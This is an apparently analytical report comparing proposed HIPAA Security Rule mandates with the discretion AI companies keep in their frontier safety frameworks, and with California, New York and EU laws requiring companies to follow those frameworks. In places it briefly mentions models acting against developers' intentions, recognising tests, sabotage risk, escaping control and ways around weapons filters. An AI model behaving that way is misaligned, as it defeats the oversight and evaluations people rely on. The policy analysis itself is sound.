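HHS replies that attackers pick small providers because they are easy targets, and that a breach at one can spread to others. It describes a small Colorado hospital that was attacked in 2019 and paid more than one ransom because the first set of keys did not unlock all its data. Recovery took a full year of one employee's time. HHS considered exempting small and rural providers from penetration testing, which would have saved them about $266 million a year. It concluded that an exemption would encourage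 them to spend less on security and make them more attractive to criminals.

This shows that small providers need good security, but not that they can afford it. On affordability, HHS relies on its own estimate that the proposal would cost each establishment an average of $1,235 a year. It generally considers a cost significant if it exceeds 3 per cent of revenue, and by that test the cost would be significant for almost no small provider. But mental health practices with fewer than five employees have an average revenue of about $189,000, so their costs would become significant at about $5,700 a year, or 4.6 times the estimate. The estimate leaves out encryption, so a practice with old equipment could face costs that high.

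HHS points to grants, discounts and free security tools that could help, but the proposal provides no money tied to the new duties. Such money would answer the objection better than an exemption, because patients at a rural clinic have as much to lose from a breach as anyone else.

### Eight months to comply

Organisations would have 240 days from publication of a final rule to comply. The rule would take effect after 60 days, and HHS chose the shortest compliance period the law allows, 180 days, for the remainder. In 2003, HHS gave most organisations more than two years to meet a less detailed rule.

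HHS argues that most of the proposal only spells out existing obligations and that the rise in attacks makes delay dangerous. The proposal would allow up to a year after the rule took effect to update contracts with business associates, but those associates would have to meet the new safeguards by the regular compliance date.

The argument about existing obligations is fair to a hospital that should have encrypted its laptops in 2015 and ignored the problem, but less fair to one that assessed a safeguard properly, declined it for a good reason and recorded why, as the rule allowed. That hospital would have the same eight months to comply. It might also have to compete for consultants, since many organisations would need their first penetration test at about the same time. HHS could meet most of this objection by keeping the short deadline for cheap, widely available measures, such as encryption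 on modern laptops, and allowing longer for network changes and small providers.

### Rigid in some places, vague in others

Critics could object that HHS sets the same deadlines for very different organisations. A large hospital can automate the removal of a departing worker's access within an hour, but a clinic with no IT staff may have to phone its software supplier, perhaps outside working hours. Still, leaving access open is dangerous, as the former contractor's break-ins at Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants showed. A limit of one working day might prevent most such break-ins and be easier for a clinic to meet.

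HHS did allow for some of the problems that fixed deadlines cause. For example, if a patch would itself endanger ePHI, an organisation could delay it, provided it used compensating controls until a safe patch became available.

Fixed requirements also go out of date. HHS considered letting organisations replace multi-factor authentication with any better method that emerged. It decided against this because the experts it spoke to expected multi-factor authentication to remain the most secure method, but it promised to reconsider if that changed. HHS rarely revises the Security Rule, so organisations have little reason to expect a prompt change.

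HHS tried to keep other requirements current by referring to outside standards without naming them. It did this for both encryption and passwords, which would have to follow the current recommendations of "authoritative sources". The EHR Association objected in November 2026 that organisations would have to guess what such phrases meant and that enforcement would be uneven. It pointed out that HHS's breach notification guidance already names particular NIST publications, so a rule can name a source without favouring any one technology.

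This is a good objection, and HHS has particular reason to take it seriously because it lost the M.D. Anderson case partly by not specifying how much encryption was enough. A hospital fined for weak passwords could similarly argue that it had followed one authoritative source while OCR expected it to follow another.

The association's own solution could leave hospitals following old advice. It wants HHS to name the guidelines produced by the 405(d) programme, a partnership between government and industry that a 2015 law created to develop voluntary security practices. The association reports that the programme has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main guidelines in 2023. If HHS made those guidelines the legal standard and then neglected the programme, hospitals would have to keep following them as they aged. HHS could instead name NIST's standards for encryption and passwords,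 including later versions, and give hospitals time to adapt after each change.

### The delay

Comments closed on 7 March 2025. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda, a list of planned rules and non-binding target dates, was published in September 2025 with a date of May 2026 for final action. HHS did not issue a final rule by the end of that month. The next agenda, released by early July 2026, moved the proposal to "long-term actions" with a date of July 2027. Clark Hill explains that this category generally means an agency does not expect to finish within 12 months.

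The proposal is still pending. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, takes the new date as a sign that HHS intends to adopt at least some of it, probably the less controversial parts. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) also considers a final rule likely in some form, despite strong industry opposition and hopes that OCR would quietly drop it. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) welcomed the time to improve the text but warned that waiting "isn't cost-free". The association wants HHS to publish a new proposal, which would mean another round of comments and probably a later date.

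HHS has not explained the delay. Clark Hill suggests that HHS may still be working through the comments, that the Trump administration may be reviewing a proposal it inherited, or that HHS may be planning to narrow the proposal, but it calls all three explanations speculative. Some circumstantial evidence supports the second explanation. In October 2026 HHS issued a final rule on health record software, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it described as deregulatory. In November it completed changes to the Privacy Rule that it had presented partly as a way to reduce burdens. An administration that favours such rules might well hesitate over one that would cost $9 billion in its first year. But two examples do not prove a motive, and HHS could have withdrawn the proposal if it only wanted to get rid of it.

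HIPAA rules also tend to take years, whatever their content. Alder (2026) calculates in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that the Privacy Rule changes took five years, 11 months and 6 days from proposal to final rule. At that pace, the Security Rule changes would be final in December 2030. In 2009, Congress gave HHS three years to write a rule on sharing penalties with the people harmed by a violation. HHS now plans to publish a first draft in November 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

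This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay comes from two decades of reliance on flexible rules. Reliance certainly makes it harder to turn them into mandates. Organisations have bought equipment, signed contracts and set budgets on the understanding that they could decline some safeguards, and a mandate would make them all change within the same eight months. They also have trade associations and lawyers ready to oppose it. But the Privacy Rule changes took even longer, even though HHS had presented them partly as a relief to the industry. HHS also combined the end of the addressable category with many new duties and an extension to employers. A shorter proposal along the lines NCVHS suggested might have moved faster.

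Meanwhile, OCR can still enforce the current rule. The delay probably matters less for encryption than for the new duties. HHS wrote in the proposal that encryption is now reasonable and appropriate in most circumstances, so the existing test already requires most organisations to use it. To require penetration testing or multi-factor authentication under the current rule, OCR would have to argue that an organisation needed them to meet a more general duty.

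## How much discretion frontier safety frameworks leave, and how companies have used it

In 2025 HHS proposed removing most of the choice hospitals have over their safeguards. AI companies have mostly moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 and early 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each revised their safety frameworks in ways that left more to their own judgment.

A framework can leave five decisions to the company: whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which safeguards are good enough, whether a competitor's conduct justifies weaker ones, who approves an exception, and whether to rewrite the framework.

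Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For the other companies, the wording below comes from the 2025 frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared. Those companies may have revised them since.

### Has the model reached the threshold?

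One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. The company considers it met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain in a year.

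The definition is fairly precise, but applying it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. The company clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, a steady pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

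Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

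Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the distinction could affect what Anthropic has to do, because its policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A decision based on future models may not trigger that requirement yet.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold is easier to check. It requires a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but now says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

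Thresholds for misuse tend to be vaguer. Many depend on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Stelling and colleagues found no company that said how likely such a disaster would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

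### Which safeguards are enough?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that a model at each "AI Safety Level" needed. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It recommends instead that a developer make "a strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

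Anthropic is firmer about models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It promises filters at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, and rewards for finding ways around the filters. It may change the details but says it will keep the measures "equally or more robust".

OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models with what it calls High capability but doesn't commit to them. Google DeepMind lists measures it "may include". None of the twelve companies set a measurable target, such as blocking 99 per cent of attempts to trick a model into helping with a weapon. A court asked to enforce these promises would have the same difficulty the Fifth Circuit had with the requirement for "a mechanism" to encrypt.

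Promises about protecting model weights are often more specific. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, and Google DeepMind refers to the research institute RAND's scale of security levels. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow these measures from ordinary cybersecurity, whereas safeguards against AI misuse have no similar history to draw on.

### Does a competitor's conduct justify weaker safeguards?

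The Security Rule has no clause that lets a hospital decline encryption because another hospital has. Several AI frameworks, however, make a developer's commitments depend partly on what its competitors do. Until February 2026, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since its own model would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind added a provision on marginal risk in 2025, and OpenAI has one too. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model may not meet it if a rival's model is already as dangerous.

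The main worry about these clauses, which Stelling and colleagues report, is that companies could lower their standards together. Each time one company relaxes its standards, the others have a lower baseline to compare themselves with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

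The industry's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A company needs to know a lot about its rivals to apply such a clause fairly, and it has an interest in believing that they are careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

Anthropic's current policy does set a procedure for this judgment. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

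Anthropic has also promised to delay development in two situations that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it must make a strong case for safety before continuing. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, it must contain that risk at least as well as they have.

The promise about a clear lead may rarely apply. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading US developers "are rarely more than a few months apart".

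### Who approves exceptions and revisions?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If an argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

OpenAI's leadership can decide without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that might review its decisions but now refers to an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft assigns risk decisions to particular senior executives and subjects its framework to internal audit.

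| Decision | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI research sped up enough to reach the threshold? | Progress has doubled, or the company expects it to | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Are the safeguards enough? | "A strong argument" | "Potential safeguards" | Measures it "may include" |
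| Can rivals' conduct count? | Yes, with a published explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Leadership, though the board can reverse it | "Appropriate governance function" |

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company records them in a public change log. Unlike HHS, a company doesn't have to ask for public comment before changing a voluntary commitment.

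### Two commitments under the addressable test

Some AI commitments can go through the same test that hospitals apply to addressable safeguards.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes its safeguards. It promises to keep its practices in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose it turned off its biological weapons filter for one group of customers because the filter kept blocking legitimate research. If this was noteworthy, Anthropic would have to disclose it in the next report and explain how it affected the overall risk, though the policy doesn't explicitly require it to give its reasons. If the change was permanent, Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to avoid a significant increase in risk, and its separate promise about weapons filters would call for an equally robust replacement. The duty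 to find a substitute is weaker if the lapse is temporary.

OpenAI commits to using safeguards on a model with High capability. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a report to the Safety Advisory Group. Since the framework lists only potential safeguards, OpenAI can leave one out without breaking its commitment. Leadership can also accept the risk that remains. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision.

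| | Addressable safeguard | Anthropic's published safeguards | OpenAI's safeguards for High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation justify a departure in writing? | Yes | It must report a noteworthy departure and its effect on risk | It must publish its reasoning for a major release, but not a reason for each omission |
| Must it adopt an alternative? | Yes, if reasonable and appropriate | For lasting changes, it must try to avoid significantly more risk | No particular one |
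| Who sees the record? | The organisation's own staff, and OCR if it asks | The public, with redactions; the board, the trust and at least 200 employees in full | The advisory group and leadership; the public sees part of it |

Outsiders can therefore learn more about these decisions than patients can learn about a hospital's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on the danger that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions, while a hospital might file a single sentence about the cost of encryption. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

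But under the Security Rule, a hospital must adopt a safeguard if it is reasonable and appropriate, and OCR can disagree with the hospital's judgment. Neither company's commitments include such a step. A reader who finds Anthropic's argument weak can only criticise it, except where a law gives a regulator more power.

### The White House promises

Two studies have tried to measure how seriously companies take their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. They studied the original seven companies, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limited access to its model weights. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen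 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

On average, companies satisfied 53 per cent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had had only a few months to publish anything.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.) They scored highest on marking sound and images as AI-generated, averaging 92 per cent. But half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of these received the full score because they had nothing to mark.

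Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, so a score of 53 per cent does not mean that companies broke almost half their promises. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, for example. The scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did.

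Some of the promises were too vague for anyone to judge whether the companies had kept them. For example, the companies had promised to advance privacy and to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

### How the frameworks scored

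Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI scored what companies promise in twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked for consistency. Firm wording scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | White House promises with public evidence, to the end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 |
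|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The median framework scored 18 per cent. The columns use different scales, so the lower numbers on the right don't mean that companies behave better than they promise.

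The framework scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A hypothetical framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, which may be a more useful figure. Companies could therefore make much stronger promises, especially about governance, by adopting commitments that others have already made. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on involving internal auditors.

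Under this method, a company can score well by promising something it never does, or by setting a threshold so high that no model reaches it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent. Other ratings rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

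Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version drops a firm commitment to pause, which would probably lower the score because firm wording earned more points. New duties to publish risk reports might raise it again.

OCR's auditors asked for internal documents, which was not possible in either study. Both studies are better evidence of what companies tell the public than of how safe their models are.

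### Weaker promises, with and without reasons

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was never quite absolute. Under a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which might not mean pausing.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and it separated Anthropic's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

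Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason for dropping the pause was that a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

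That is a coherent argument against an unconditional pause, but it doesn't fully explain the rewrite. The previous policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, so Anthropic could have kept the pause and used that exception when needed. In the rewrite's favour, the new policy gives more detail on how Anthropic must justify such a decision, and it requires the board and the trust to approve when the argument is important.

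Critics also dispute the strategy behind it. Amodei defends his "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this draws other companies into a race on speed as well as a race on responsible practices. He thinks that is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate".

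The rewrite soon had practical consequences. Version 2.2 had set a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development and required specific safeguards once it was met. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met a similar threshold, the rewritten policy only recommended that the industry have security strong enough to stop attackers backed by major states. Anthropic itself planned to complete ambitious research projects on how to achieve such security and to take other measures, such as monitoring its internal work more closely.

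Other companies explained less. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and found that the newer ones made weaker promises with no clear justification. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor its safeguards after release, including attempted misuse and continued testing, but the new version refers only to "post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind had also said that new test results would lead it to update its case for a model's safety, but now it says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.

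xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. In February 2025 it had promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some situations. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing, and it said only that it "may notify" the authorities. OpenAI had also removed something from an early version of its framework, a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk.

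These companies may have kept or even improved their internal practices. Outsiders can't tell, so Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish change logs that give reasons for the changes. They cite Anthropic's February rewrite as proof that this is feasible, even though the rewrite removed an important commitment.

Some revisions made Anthropic's policy stricter. The April 2026 revision gave the trust power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The July revision required the company to disclose every redaction in a public report, at least in general terms, but it also narrowed the requirement to share the full report with staff, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

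### Missing frameworks and a missing safety report

Stelling and colleagues list six Seoul signatories that had published no framework: Mistral, Zhipu, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. Inflection had also made the White House promises, on which it scored 37 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent Chinese developers, published no frameworks either, but they broke no promise because they had not signed the Seoul commitments. A count of broken promises therefore makes them look better than Mistral, even though Mistral at least signed the commitments.

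The clearest missed commitment in the study involves xAI. The company had promised in its framework to share its safety test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

xAI had also published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, released in August, left those thresholds out. Since they were only in a draft, xAI did not break a final commitment, but it removed them when they had just become inconvenient.

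### Restraint that cost something

Companies have also held back when no published rule clearly required it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Lotz reports that he described the delay as proactive and not a response to any security incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

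Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a broader step, pausing the general release of new advanced models.

The effect on Anthropic's business is hard to measure. Six weeks is a long time if competitors are only a few months behind, and the staff could have been building products. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors did not seem to think it had harmed the company.

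Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait for all developers of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which is at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one.

Critics of Anthropic were not satisfied. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and a two-week wait would barely slow that work.

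The delay shows that a company can use discretion to be more careful than its rules require. It is weaker evidence that commitments work, because nine months earlier Anthropic had removed its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic chose the length of this pause and can change it.

Other examples involve promises that Anthropic had made. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for any later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required a similar analysis. In autumn 2026 it committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says the evaluators have started work.

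Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached one of its goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic judged its own success, though, and it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

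Most of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had not visibly kept their promise to share information with the government. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with doing so, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

### Breaking a promise and changing it first

A company can break a commitment by failing to do what its framework requires. It can also change the framework so that the requirement no longer applies, which breaks no commitment but may leave the public with less protection.

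| Case | Promise | What the company did | Broken or amended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Test models every three months | Finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months | Broken and disclosed, then amended |
| xAI, July 2025 | Share test results | Released Grok 4 without a model card | Broken |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Use listed evidence to monitor safeguards | Replaced the list with a general phrase | Amended without a clear reason |
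| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Removed the unconditional commitment | Amended with reasons |

The three-day delay was trivial, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's public history of its policy includes a review of the first year, in which the company admitted to four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). Besides the late tests, it had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

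Anthropic concluded from this review that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible. It said that the three-month schedule had led teams to rush their tests, so a longer interval may well have improved the tests. But a company that loosens requirements after missing them will have a better compliance record the next year even if its conduct stays the same.

Vague promises have a similar effect. Anthropic's policy specified three months, so it was easy to see that its tests were three days late. It would be hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken a promise to update its safety case "if deemed necessary". Specific commitments therefore expose a company to criticism that a vaguer competitor avoids, which is a reason to be cautious about ranking companies by the number of promises they have broken.

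Amending a promise openly is better than ignoring it, because critics can compare the old and new versions and dispute the company's reasons for the change. But they may not have time to object before the change takes effect. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

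## Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

Until 2026, an AI company that weakened its safety framework rarely faced more than criticism. California now requires large developers to publish the revised framework with a justification, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union's rules have a related structure.

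These laws fall between voluntary promises and ordinary regulations. The new state laws list the topics a framework must cover, but each company writes most of its own promises on each topic.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

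Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

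The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The words "comply with" make SB 53 more than a disclosure law, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the statute.

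A company can still rewrite its framework at any time. It must review the text at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind would now have to publish reasons for changes like those it left unexplained in 2025. However, the law sets no standard for the justification and does not prevent a company from weakening a promise. A company might also change its practice almost a month before the public learns about it, although the state could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes a new one.

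Developers also have several reporting duties:

- When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If Grok 4 had come out a year later and was above the computing threshold, xAI could not lawfully have released it without such a report.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
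- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so the total could be much higher if a court treated each day or each model as a separate violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

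### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to SB 53. Companies do not have to comply with the Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

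The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same ten topics. It also copies the duty to comply with the framework and the 30-day rule for changes. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase California's law omits. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

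New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting requirements. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years and pay a share of its running costs. That funding could matter as much as the office's powers, given how much understaffing has limited OCR. The state's attorney general, not the office, would sue a company for breaking its framework.

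Illinois has enacted a law of the same general type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a company's framework is one way to show that it has met them. The Act, as adopted in 2024, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

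These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission enforces them, and under the original timetable it could impose fines from August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a ready-made way to comply. Zhang and colleagues explain that signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show equivalent compliance in another way. A signatory agrees to have a Safety and Security Framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework should define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what current models can do. The company also estimates when it might build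 a model that passes the highest tier, so the authorities can prepare.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. When a signatory updates its framework, it sends the Commission's AI Office the new version, including a log of what changed and why.

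| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Signatories with systemic-risk models; others must show equivalent compliance |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Signatories agree to, and the Act separately requires them to reduce risk |
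| How can the company change it? | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Two or five days for some of the most serious |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney general, with a specialist office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

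Under the European arrangement, a company that promises very little in its framework still has a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a vague framework is poor evidence that the company has met it. This is an important advantage over SB 53, which has no such general duty. The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the statute's opening findings and attached no penalty to it.

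### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The US government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress dropped a first proposal to ban state AI rules, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general then opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws.

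On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge those they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order did not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

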